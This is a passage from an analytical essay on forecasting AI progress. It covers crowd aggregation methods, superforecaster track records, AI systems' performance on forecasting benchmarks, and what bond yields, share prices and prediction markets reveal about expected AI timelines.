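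A commenter on Sevilla's post proposed first asking well-calibrated people with no special knowledge of the subject, then treating their answer as the prior and moving the experts' average away from it.

### When the crowd shares an error

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It happened in July 2025. Extremizing away from 50% would have made this miss much worse:

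| Factor | Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.8 |
| 1.73 | 0.15% | 0.997 | −6.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.0085% | 0.9998 | −9.4 |

Only the log score changes much. The log score of a small probability is nearly equal to its log-odds, so multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 makes the penalty about 2.5 times as large.

AI won gold, so moving from 2.3% to 0.0085% would have lowered the log score by 5.6. If AI had not won, the move would have improved the score by only 0.023. The adjustment improves the score on average only if events that superforecasters put at 2.3% happen less than about once in 240 times. That might be true of coups and border wars, where little usually changes from one year to the next. It is a bold assumption about AI, because forecasters had few precedents to practise on.

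Extremizing is based on the idea that forecasters are too cautious because each has only a fragment of the evidence. If they instead all assume that progress will be slow, their forecasts look the same, and extremizing makes the error larger. Alur and colleagues make a similar point about their own system, where the correction helps only when the forecast is already on the right side of 50%. Extremizing is also riskier when forecasts are published openly, because the formula counts a forecast copied from the crowd as new evidence.

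The commenter's proposal would have done better here. Domain experts in the same tournament gave AI 8.6%. Taking the superforecasters' 2.3% as the prior and moving the experts' figure away from it by a factor of 1.73 gives 21%. But the superforecasters had plenty of information about AI, so their forecast was not a real prior, and it is easy to find a baseline that gives a good answer once the outcome is known.

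### Finding a correct minority

Extremizing away from 50% can't move a forecast to the other side of 50%. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that can overrule the majority, even when nobody has a track record. It requires two answers from each person:

1. What is your answer to the question?
2. What percentage of people do you think will give each answer?

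The organiser then compares the actual votes with the average prediction and selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Prelec and colleagues call this answer "surprisingly popular".

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no. The yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while the no voters expect to be in the minority because they can see why others would get it wrong. The average prediction for the "yes" vote is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it. "No" wins because it gets more votes than people predicted.

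Prelec and colleagues explain the logic by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 90% of people would vote yes if it were, and 60% would if it were not. "Yes" wins a majority either way, so we can't learn the answer from the majority. People know these percentages but not which case is true, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, lower than they predicted, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital.

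Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because people on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions with identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

They tested the method on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, partly because people there mostly predicted a near-even split, which limited how often the method's answer could differ from the majority's. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors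 than picking the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The art price example is the closest parallel to AI forecasting. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional's vote reflected the shared knowledge that expensive works are rare, so the majority vote counted that knowledge repeatedly. The surprisingly popular method effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%. Votes on whether a dramatic AI breakthrough is coming may have the same problem, because the forecasters all know that such breakthroughs are rare.

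The method may work less well on questions about the future. Every item in the tests already had an answer, and in the Philadelphia case some people knew it, whereas nobody in 2022 knew who would win gold in 2025. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest asking "Given current evidence, is it more likely or not that…?", which acknowledges this limit but doesn't remove it. The method also produces an answer rather than a probability, so it can't be used to distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% one.

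Picking the surprisingly popular answer might work especially badly on AI questions, because the consensus is easy to look up. If people know roughly how everyone else will vote, their predictions will closely match the actual vote, and random noise may decide which answer counts as surprisingly popular. Respondents could also cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they favour. For controversial topics, Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people under a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards honest answers.

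The method does guard against mistaken minority views that people expect to be more common than they are. For example, almost everyone has heard of people who think the moon landings were faked. If respondents expect 10% of others to say so and only 5% do, the method rejects that answer, however sure the 5% are.

### Bolder than the crowd, or against it

Suppose the crowd's forecast is 70% and one forecaster says 90%. The 90% forecast has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is above 80%, the midpoint between the two. That is plausible when the crowd's members have separate evidence. But the forecaster may know nothing that the crowd doesn't, and may only be intuitively making the same adjustment as an extremizing formula with a = 2.5, which turns 70% into about 89%. The fair test is whether they beat an extremized aggregate, such as the Metaculus Prediction. If they don't,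 a simple calculation from the crowd's forecasts would do at least as well.

A forecaster who beats the consensus may have new information, or may be good at judging how much the crowd's evidence overlaps. For example, someone who knows that most of a panel relied on the same two reports would know not to make the average more extreme. If the crowd shares an error, a forecaster who goes further in the same direction makes that error with more confidence.

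This arithmetic doesn't support a forecaster who is on the other side of 50% from the crowd, because multiplying the log odds by a positive factor can't move 30% above 50%. That forecaster needs a reason to think the crowd shares a mistake. It helps if they can accurately explain why most people disagree with them, as the people who knew about Harrisburg could, but plenty of people who are wrong can do this too.

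A dissenter who is right improves the forecast much more than someone who is merely bolder than the consensus. Suppose one forecaster had given AI a 40% chance of Olympiad gold. Averaging that equally with the superforecasters' 2.3%, on the log-odds scale, gives 11%. Because AI did win gold, this improves the log score from −3.8 to −2.2. If AI had failed, the same average would have worsened the score by less than 0.1. Including the dissenter would therefore have improved the expected score as long as the true chance was above about 6%.

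A dissenter may be taking the crowd's evidence further or contradicting it, and it isn't always obvious which. Say the crowd gives AGI a 25% chance by some year and a dissenter gives it 60%. If a reasonable prior was 5%, the evidence has already raised the crowd's forecast a long way, and moving that forecast 1.8 times as far from the prior in log-odds gives 60%. The dissenter is then taking the crowd's evidence further. If the prior was 40%, the evidence has lowered the crowd's forecast, extremizing would push it below 25%, and the dissenter is contradicting the evidence.

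## Do some forecasters beat the crowd repeatedly?

A forecaster who beats the crowd once may have been lucky, so the test of skill is whether the same people do it again on new questions. The best data come from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. It drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016, *Superforecasting*).

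### The Good Judgment Project

Five academic teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical and economic questions, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had launched partly to find out whether some people are naturally better at prediction.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and completed about two hours of tests and an hour of training. Each of the four seasons lasted about nine months. The project assigned people to forecast alone, forecast in a team, or trade on a play-money market. Those who stated probabilities could update them as often as they liked and received a Brier score for every day a question was open. These scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale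 used so far. Anyone who skipped a question got the average score of the active forecasters in their group, so avoiding hard questions didn't help.

After each season, the project invited the top 2% of each group to become superforecasters and put them on teams together for the next season.

### How much of the lead lasted

About 70% of the first year's superforecasters remained superforecasters in the second year, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). If the rankings had been pure luck, about 2% of them would have finished in the top 2% again. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between all forecasters' performance in one year and the next.

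Those two numbers are inconsistent if only personal skill carries over. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about 27% of the top 2% should stay there the next year. Something else probably raised the superforecasters' scores, and the obvious candidate is their new teams, where they could share information with other strong forecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), the project's own account, concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

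Forecasters who never reached the top 2% give a cleaner test, because nobody moved them to an elite team. Atanasov and colleagues compared these people's rankings in consecutive seasons and found a correlation of 0.38 for those who stated probabilities and 0.20 for market traders, whose earnings can depend on one large bet. With a correlation of 0.38, someone two standard deviations above average in one season (the top 2%) should be about 0.76 above it in the next (roughly the top quarter). The correlation for the whole pool is probably higher, since leaving out the best people narrows the range of skill.

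### Did they beat the crowd?

In the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to run them as a separate crowd. The table gives the aggregate Brier scores on 136 questions.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Play-money market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team forecasts, weighted and extremized | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The superforecasters' crowds were 21% more accurate overall than the ordinary teams' crowds, with less than a third as many members. Even a simple average of two superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people, scored about 0.176, against 0.228 for a simple average of the ordinary teams (lower is better). The two kinds of crowd were about equally well calibrated, but the superforecasters were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

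This shows that a small crowd of proven forecasters can beat a large unselected one, but it doesn't show that one person can. The third season's scores allow a rough comparison between individuals and a crowd. New superforecasters individually averaged about 0.19 to 0.20 and returning ones about 0.17, while the better of the two ordinary markets scored 0.211. The typical superforecaster seems to have beaten an ordinary crowd's market price, but superforecasters had teammates to consult, and the market price was not extremized.

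A more famous claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. technicalities and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, traced it to a study that compared the analysts' prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's best aggregate. That aggregate combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to those with good records, and pushed the result toward 0% or 100%. The researchers chose this aggregation method after the fact from about 20. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

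### Economists who hardly differ

Professional economic forecasters look much more alike in skill. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2012), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Some participants would have better records by luck alone, so the researchers simulated the records of equally able forecasters and checked whether the real ones were more spread out. They found little sign that the best forecasters were more skilled than the rest, although a fairly small group was truly bad.

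Later, in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better*, Clements (2020) applied a similar test to the probabilities that economists in the same kind of survey gave to ranges of outcomes, but found that some people really were better, possibly because newcomers struggle with this more complicated task. In *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, Rich and Tracy (2021) found lasting differences between participants in the European Central Bank's survey, with some doing relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones.

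Several differences may explain why the tournament found more skill than the economic surveys. The tournament began with thousands of volunteers of very mixed ability, while the economists were already professionals using much the same data. The tournament also had hundreds of varied questions, while the economists forecast a few quantities that the same shocks affect. Forecasts of AI progress are closer to the economists' forecasts in this last respect.

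### What one person adds to a crowd

A forecaster's own score doesn't show how much they improve the crowd's forecast. If the crowd says 97%, one person says 90%, and the event happens, that person scores well but has moved the crowd's forecast in the wrong direction.

A Metaculus employee measured each user's effect on the accuracy of the community prediction by recomputing it without that user and comparing the Brier scores. More than 90% of contributions changed the score by no more than 2%. The effect shrank as more people joined, but even on questions with over 100 forecasters, one person could sometimes change the score by 5–10%.

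The average forecast improved the community prediction slightly, but the average user made it slightly worse. The two averages differ because a minority of users make most of the forecasts, and they tend to help. Among users who had answered at least 100 questions, the most helpful lowered the crowd's Brier score by 0.0021 per question and the least helpful raised it by 0.0016. The community prediction's Brier score is usually above 0.1, so even the most helpful of these users improved it by about 2% at most.

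People with better scores tended to help the crowd more, but the relationship was loose. Among users with an average Brier score of about 0.25, which anyone can get by always answering 50%, about as many helped the crowd as harmed it.

Forecasts closer to 0 or 1 than the community prediction tended to improve it, and less extreme ones tended to make it worse. The analyst saw this as another sign that the community prediction should be extremized. The pattern appeared only in percentage changes to the Brier score, and the analyst ran no statistical tests on it. Forecasts below the community prediction also seemed to help slightly more than those above it, perhaps because 60–70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "no".

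Dissenters had surprisingly little effect, partly because the community prediction is a median, so an extreme forecast can move it no more than a moderate one on the same side. Suppose a crowd's middle three forecasts are 68%, 70% and 72%. Adding a forecast of 60% moves the median to 69%, and so does adding a forecast of 5%.

Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the same kind of calculation to weight forecasters. They measured how much including each person had improved the crowd's past scores, dropped everyone whose effect was negative, and weighted the rest by the size of their contribution. In forecasts of current events, this beat both the simple average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. The method gives more weight to people who are right when the crowd is wrong, such as the dissenter in the earlier two-event example,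 who scored worse than the crowd but improved its forecast.

The Good Judgment Project weighted its forecasters partly by their individual accuracy. By the fourth season, its most accurate ordinary forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. The project had three seasons of varied questions on which to test such uneven weights, which would be reckless for a panel of economists with 40 quarterly results.

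### How much luck can do

If 500 equally skilled people enter a contest, about 11 of them (2.3%) will finish at least two standard deviations above the mean by chance, and they will look gifted.

More questions reduce the role of luck, but slowly. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, is truly 0.02 better than the crowd's on average, which would be a large advantage over a good crowd. Suppose also that the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n independent questions, the average difference then has a standard error of 0.15/√n.

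The advantage must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving 0.02 = 2.8 × 0.15/√n gives n = 441 questions. All four seasons of the IARPA tournament had 482 resolved questions. With 100 questions, the chance of detecting the advantage is about one in four.

A weaker forecaster can also easily win a contest. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation of a 50-question tournament in which a forecaster whose forecasts were noisy enough to score 6.5% worse than a perfect forecaster's still won 24% of the time.

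The 441 questions must also be independent. If the differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.01, no number of questions can provide more information than 100 independent ones. The correlation is probably higher for questions about AI, so even 500 may be too few.

### Correct calls on extreme outcomes

People often become known as good forecasters by predicting something dramatic that nearly everyone else missed. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a model and find the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

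Suppose two economists forecast inflation using equally good but noisy indicators. Inflation varies around its normal level with a standard deviation of 1, and each indicator equals actual inflation plus random noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in each indicator is therefore noise, so the best forecast of inflation's deviation from normal is half the deviation the indicator shows. One economist forecasts this way, and the other takes the indicator at face value. An outcome counts as extreme if inflation is more than two standard deviations above normal.

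| | Takes the indicator at face value | Halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share of extreme outcomes predicted | 64% | 6% |
| Share of extreme predictions that were right | 18% | 61% |

The first economist correctly predicts about ten times as many extreme outcomes, but has twice the squared error. Anyone who remembers only the successes will pick the wrong economist. More than four in five of the first economist's extreme predictions failed, so counting those failures is enough to reveal the problem.

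Denrell and Fang's argument depends on the forecasters having evidence of similar quality. Someone with a much better indicator would also predict more extreme outcomes, and would deserve a reputation for skill. A correct extreme call is therefore weak evidence of skill until we know how many similar calls the person made and how their ordinary forecasts turned out. AI forecasts are also harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as extreme, and predicting rapid progress isn't bold if rapid progress is normal.

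### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system can answer far more questions than a person, so it can build a meaningful track record much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on dataset questions, which are generated automatically from records such as economic statistics and share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms. It compares the systems' forecasts with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

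Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above that median on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard limited to dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

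The superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024, however, so they and the newest AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard each question was, but concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that continuously improving systems are being compared with a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

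Alur and colleagues had already reported in November 2025 that their AI system matched superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. The system forecast events that had already happened, so its searches could have turned up the answers, and the researchers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, calls their study the most careful of the early parity claims but not rigorous enough to rule out leakage or noise.

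Metaculus avoids both problems by having AI bots and its paid Pro Forecasters answer the same questions before the events occur. Its head-to-head score is roughly 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. The bots trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 0.26 in summer 2026. A 20-point gap means that the Pros typically assigned about 1.22 times as much probability to the actual outcome as the bots did. At 0.26 points the ratio is 1.003, and the difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

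Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville has worked with one of the competing companies, and he compares these results to exhibition matches.

None of this establishes that AI can beat a market consensus. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, so anyone could match it by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten the price. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse. None did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would make about 26 of 527 forecasters appear to beat the price even if all were only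 as good as it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

### One system against one person, or against a crowd?

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench compares a single AI with the median of a crowd. An AI that matches that median has probably overtaken most individual superforecasters.

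But a system that enters as one forecaster may be a crowd inside. Cassi's combines forecasts from several models, and the one built by Alur and colleagues averages ten forecasts, although shared error limits the gain. Metaculus publishes comparisons of both kinds:

| Comparison | AI side | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | One system, often an ensemble | Superforecaster median from 2024 | Statistically level |
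| Metaculus teams, spring 2026 | Ten best bots, combined | Ten Pros, combined | Pros ahead by 1.25, not significant |
| Metaculus individuals, spring 2026 | Each bot | Each Pro | Nine of ten Pros beat every bot |
| Metaculus teams, summer 2026 | Ten best bots, combined | Ten Pros, combined | Pros ahead by 0.26, not significant |
| Metaculus individuals, summer 2026 | Each bot | Each Pro | Four of ten Pros beat every bot |

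In spring, the Pros were clearly ahead as individuals, but their team was barely ahead of the bots' team. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck puts one of them in the wrong place. Combining bots helped only when the bots were good. In spring, the best bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.51 points, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

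Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He thinks the next task is to learn how well they do on other kinds, such as what would happen to the stock market if a given party won an election. AGI forecasts also differ from traditional questions. AI forecasters' records come mostly from questions that resolved within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and no forecaster, human or AI, has a comparable record on dates decades away.

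## If markets are efficient, can anyone profit from a better AI forecast?

Someone who thinks the consensus on AI is wrong can act on that view without waiting decades for the outcome. They can buy or sell assets whose prices depend on other people's expectations, and profit when those expectations change. The efficient-market hypothesis implies that this seldom works. It holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably use that information to earn excess returns, which are returns above the normal reward for the risk taken.

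In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three versions of the efficient-market hypothesis by the information they cover. The weak version covers past prices, the semi-strong version covers all public information, and the strong version also covers private information. Under the semi-strong version, readers of a published argument that AI will soon need far more memory chips can't expect to gain by buying chipmakers' shares, because other investors have read it too.

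Prices can be wrong under the efficient market hypothesis. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who apply it to AI timelines in their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, accept that a price is almost certainly wrong, but think nobody knows in which direction. They also repeat Fama's point that nobody can test the hypothesis by itself, because calling a return excessive requires a theory of what return the risk justified. If AI shares double, investors may have underrated AI, or the gain may have been fair compensation for holding shares that could easily have collapsed.

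Markets can react quickly to information that isn't public. Chow and colleagues recount that shares in lithium producers rose 461% after hydrogen bomb tests in 1954. The economist Armen Alchian used that rise to identify lithium as the bomb material, although no public information had mentioned it. But the bomb already existed, and some people knew what was in it. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI in 2045, and Chow and colleagues say that researchers still need to test how well markets forecast over long periods.

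### Why prices can't be perfectly efficient

Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that perfectly efficient markets would remove the incentive to do the research that makes them efficient. Suppose a fund with $100 million spends $2 million a year on research on AI. If prices already reflected everything the researchers could learn, the fund would earn the market return minus 2 percentage points, so it would do better without the research. If every fund stopped, no new information would get into prices. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough for funds to earn back what they spend on research.

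A good AI forecaster can still profit, but for most people the profit only covers the cost of becoming one. People who already understand AI through their jobs spend less to get the information, so they have a better chance of making a net profit.

Shleifer and Vishny, in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), explain why large errors can also persist. Arbitrage means buying what is too cheap and selling what is too expensive, which pushes the two prices back together. In practice a small number of specialists do it, mostly with other people's money. If a mispricing grows before it shrinks, the specialist loses money, and clients who can't judge the reasoning withdraw. The specialist then has to sell just when the opportunity is largest. Professionals therefore avoid bets that might take years to pay off, and bets on AI timelines are often of that kind.

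### From AI timelines to interest rates

Chow and colleagues argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) contain a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

People who expect AI to soon make them much richer save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates. People who expect to be dead in ten years also have little reason to save. So if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction, long-term real rates would be high. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6%, and in March of that year it had been below zero. Chow and colleagues conclude that either investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years or so, or they are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can make money.

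Their equation is a standard one in economics, called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how much people prefer having things now, partly because they might not be alive later. σ measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time. With ρ = 0.01 and σ = 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 0.01 + 0.02 = 3%. Growth of 30%, a common definition of explosive growth, gives 31%.

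Nobody is certain when transformative AI will arrive, so another version of the model uses probabilities. Each year there is some chance that it arrives. If it does, everyone dies with 15% probability, and growth jumps to 30% with 85% probability. Until it arrives, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. The table shows how much various timelines, as seen from the start of 2023, add to that rate.

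| Chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, or about 6.7% a year, the model adds 6.5 points to the interest rate. The two numbers are close because a bond's fixed payment is worth almost nothing to its owner after transformative AI, when the owner is either dead or already rich. The AI's safety therefore hardly affects the rate. Raising the chance that it kills everyone from 0 to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

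The rates the model predicts are unreliable, since it gives 2.8% without any AI at a time when the actual rate was 1.6%, so Chow and colleagues rely on the differences between rows. They also found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. That evidence is thin because rates and growth both drifted down over the same decades, so the many observations may reflect little more than one shared trend.

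### What real yields imply now

Real yields have risen a good deal since the essay. The 30-year real yield averaged 2.66% in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) gives a figure of about 2.95% for 24 September. The 10-year real yield, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

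If expectations about AI explained the whole rise of 1.3 points, the model would imply roughly a 1.3% chance of transformative AI each year, or about one in five by 2043. The LEAP experts' forecast for AGI works out at about 2% a year, close to that figure. The Metaculus median of April 2030 implies nearly 19% a year. If AGI meant 30% growth, that would imply real yields above 20%. But many people who expect AGI by 2030 don't expect 30% growth to follow at once.

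AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise in yields. Chow and colleagues attributed the increase during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that the increase in 10-year yields since late February 2026 was mostly in real yields, so higher expected inflation is not the main cause. But heavy borrowing by governments, or by companies building data centres, would raise real yields even if nobody expected explosive growth.

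### Does a believer in short timelines have a trade?

The most serious objection to the interest-rate argument is that informed investors may have no way to profit from the market's error, and so no reason to correct it. Suppose an investor is sure that AI will transform the world in five years and bets that interest rates will rise. The investor benefits only if other people come to agree while money still matters. Otherwise, the winnings arrive when the investor is dead or has no use for them.

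A contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives is worthless today, even if everyone who trades it knows exactly when that will be. The payout is of no use to whoever owns the contract on the last day, so the previous owner can't expect to sell it, and neither can any owner before that.

The investor could spend more and save less, but one person's spending doesn't move interest rates, which depend on the savings of the whole world. Perhaps tens of millions of people would have to change their plans to move them. On this view, long-term rates reflect the expectations of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed traders.

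Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this, and they answer that the bet fails only if AI takes over almost overnight and investors never notice it coming. They add that it makes sense for someone who believes in short timelines to borrow at low interest rates and spend or donate the money now, even if nobody else ever agrees. That advice is sound, but few people can borrow enough to move interest rates, so it doesn't support the claim that rates reflect expert knowledge.

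People who expect rapid AI progress may also have a simpler reason not to bet on interest rates. Many of them think property will still have value afterwards, and AI shares have offered them much larger gains than bonds. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that most savers aren't preparing for transformative AI, but only weak evidence that it is far away.

Even so, the bond trade would have made money. A bond's duration, expressed in years, is roughly the percentage its price falls when interest rates rise by one percentage point. One fund that Chow and colleagues suggested betting against had a duration of 20 years, so a rise in rates from 1.6% to 2.95% would cut its price by about 27%. Someone betting against the fund would gain about that much, minus the interest they had to pay. A forecaster might have made the bet because of AI and profited because rates rose for other reasons.

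### Why share prices are ambiguous

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, consider AI companies' share prices nearly useless for inferring what investors expect, though they look like a more direct measure than interest rates. Shares are worthless if AI kills everyone, so their price can't reflect that risk the way interest rates might. Even safe AI may not enrich its makers, since a government could nationalise the technology or tax away the profits. The company that succeeds may also be private. Until Anthropic went public in November 2026, its prospects affected public share prices only indirectly.

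The remaining objection is that good news about AI could lower share prices. In the simplest formula, a share is worth its yearly profit divided by the interest rate used to discount future profits. If a company earns $10 a share every year forever and the rate is 5%, each share is worth $200. If AI triples the profit to $30 a share but raises the rate to 20%, each share is worth $150.

High prices for AI shares also don't reveal what investors expect from AGI, because nobody knows what the shares would cost without that expectation. Comparing AI shares with other shares helps a little, because the interest rate affects both. But the result is a forecast of relative profits, and AI companies' profits can boom for years without AGI.

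### Bond yields around model releases

If the interest-rate argument is right, news of a powerful AI model should raise long-term yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds instead fell around the major releases of 2023 and 2024. According to the summary in Björkegren (2026), *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the releases together left yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, a large drop given the average of about 4.25%. Under the interest-rate argument, this means that investors lowered either their estimate of the yearly chance of abundance or extinction by 3 percentage points, or their forecast of consumption growth by between 0.6 and 3 points. Over the same period, forecasters' predicted dates for AGI were getting earlier.

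Almost all the models in that sample were closed, meaning their developers kept the trained model to themselves. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. Björkegren then estimated how yields moved, relative to their trend, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. The changes below are in hundredths of a percentage point.

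| 30-year bonds | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government bonds | Down 13–18 | Up 11–15 | 27–30 |
| Inflation-protected government bonds | Down 7–10 | Up 7–9 | 15–18 |

With all 47 releases pooled, the effect was close to zero. For inflation-protected bonds, which matter most here because their yields are real rates, the effects were about half as large and often not statistically significant. Only the difference between open and closed releases held up consistently.

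Björkegren also checked whether yields moved differently when a release had shifted the Metaculus date for AGI, and found no consistent pattern, which weakens the case for inferring AI timelines from bond yields. Neither a model's strength nor its closeness to the best available model explained the movements. Companies might borrow more to build on open models, or investors might expect the gains from open models to spread more widely.

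The release dates may also have coincided with other news. Forty-seven windows of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, roughly twice the number of trading days in the period, so the windows overlap heavily. Björkegren deals with this by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. The evidence is too weak to support a date for AGI, or even to show whether better AI raises or lowers long-term yields.

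### Prediction markets and distant dates

Traders can bet on AI directly in prediction markets, but a contract on a distant date ties up their money for years. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if AGI exists by the end of 2035, and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. Ten-year government bonds yielded 5.07% in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes. At that rate, a dollar nine years from now is worth 64 cents today, so the trader should pay no more than 32 cents for "yes".

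The same trader should pay no more than 32 cents for "no", which is possible only if "yes" costs at least 68 cents. Between 32 and 68 cents, someone who thinks "yes" has a 50% chance has no reason to trade, so the price could stay at 35 or 65 cents without anyone who holds that belief correcting it. For a contract that settles in one year, the gap is only from 48 to 52 cents. An exchange can shrink the gap by paying interest on the money held in contracts.

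A "yes" contract on AGI also pays out only when AGI exists, and a dollar may be less useful then. Traders who expect explosive growth should therefore bid below their own probability estimate, which pushes the price down. A trader can also be right about AI and still lose money because of how the contract defines AGI. Manifold avoids some of these problems by using play money, but its traders can't earn real money by correcting obvious errors.

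### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

The best-known attempt to make money from a dissenting AI forecast is the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI at OpenAI, which fired him in 2024 and alleged that he had shared internal information. He disputes this account. In June 2024, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026), he published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*. The essay argued that AGI could arrive far sooner than most people expected.

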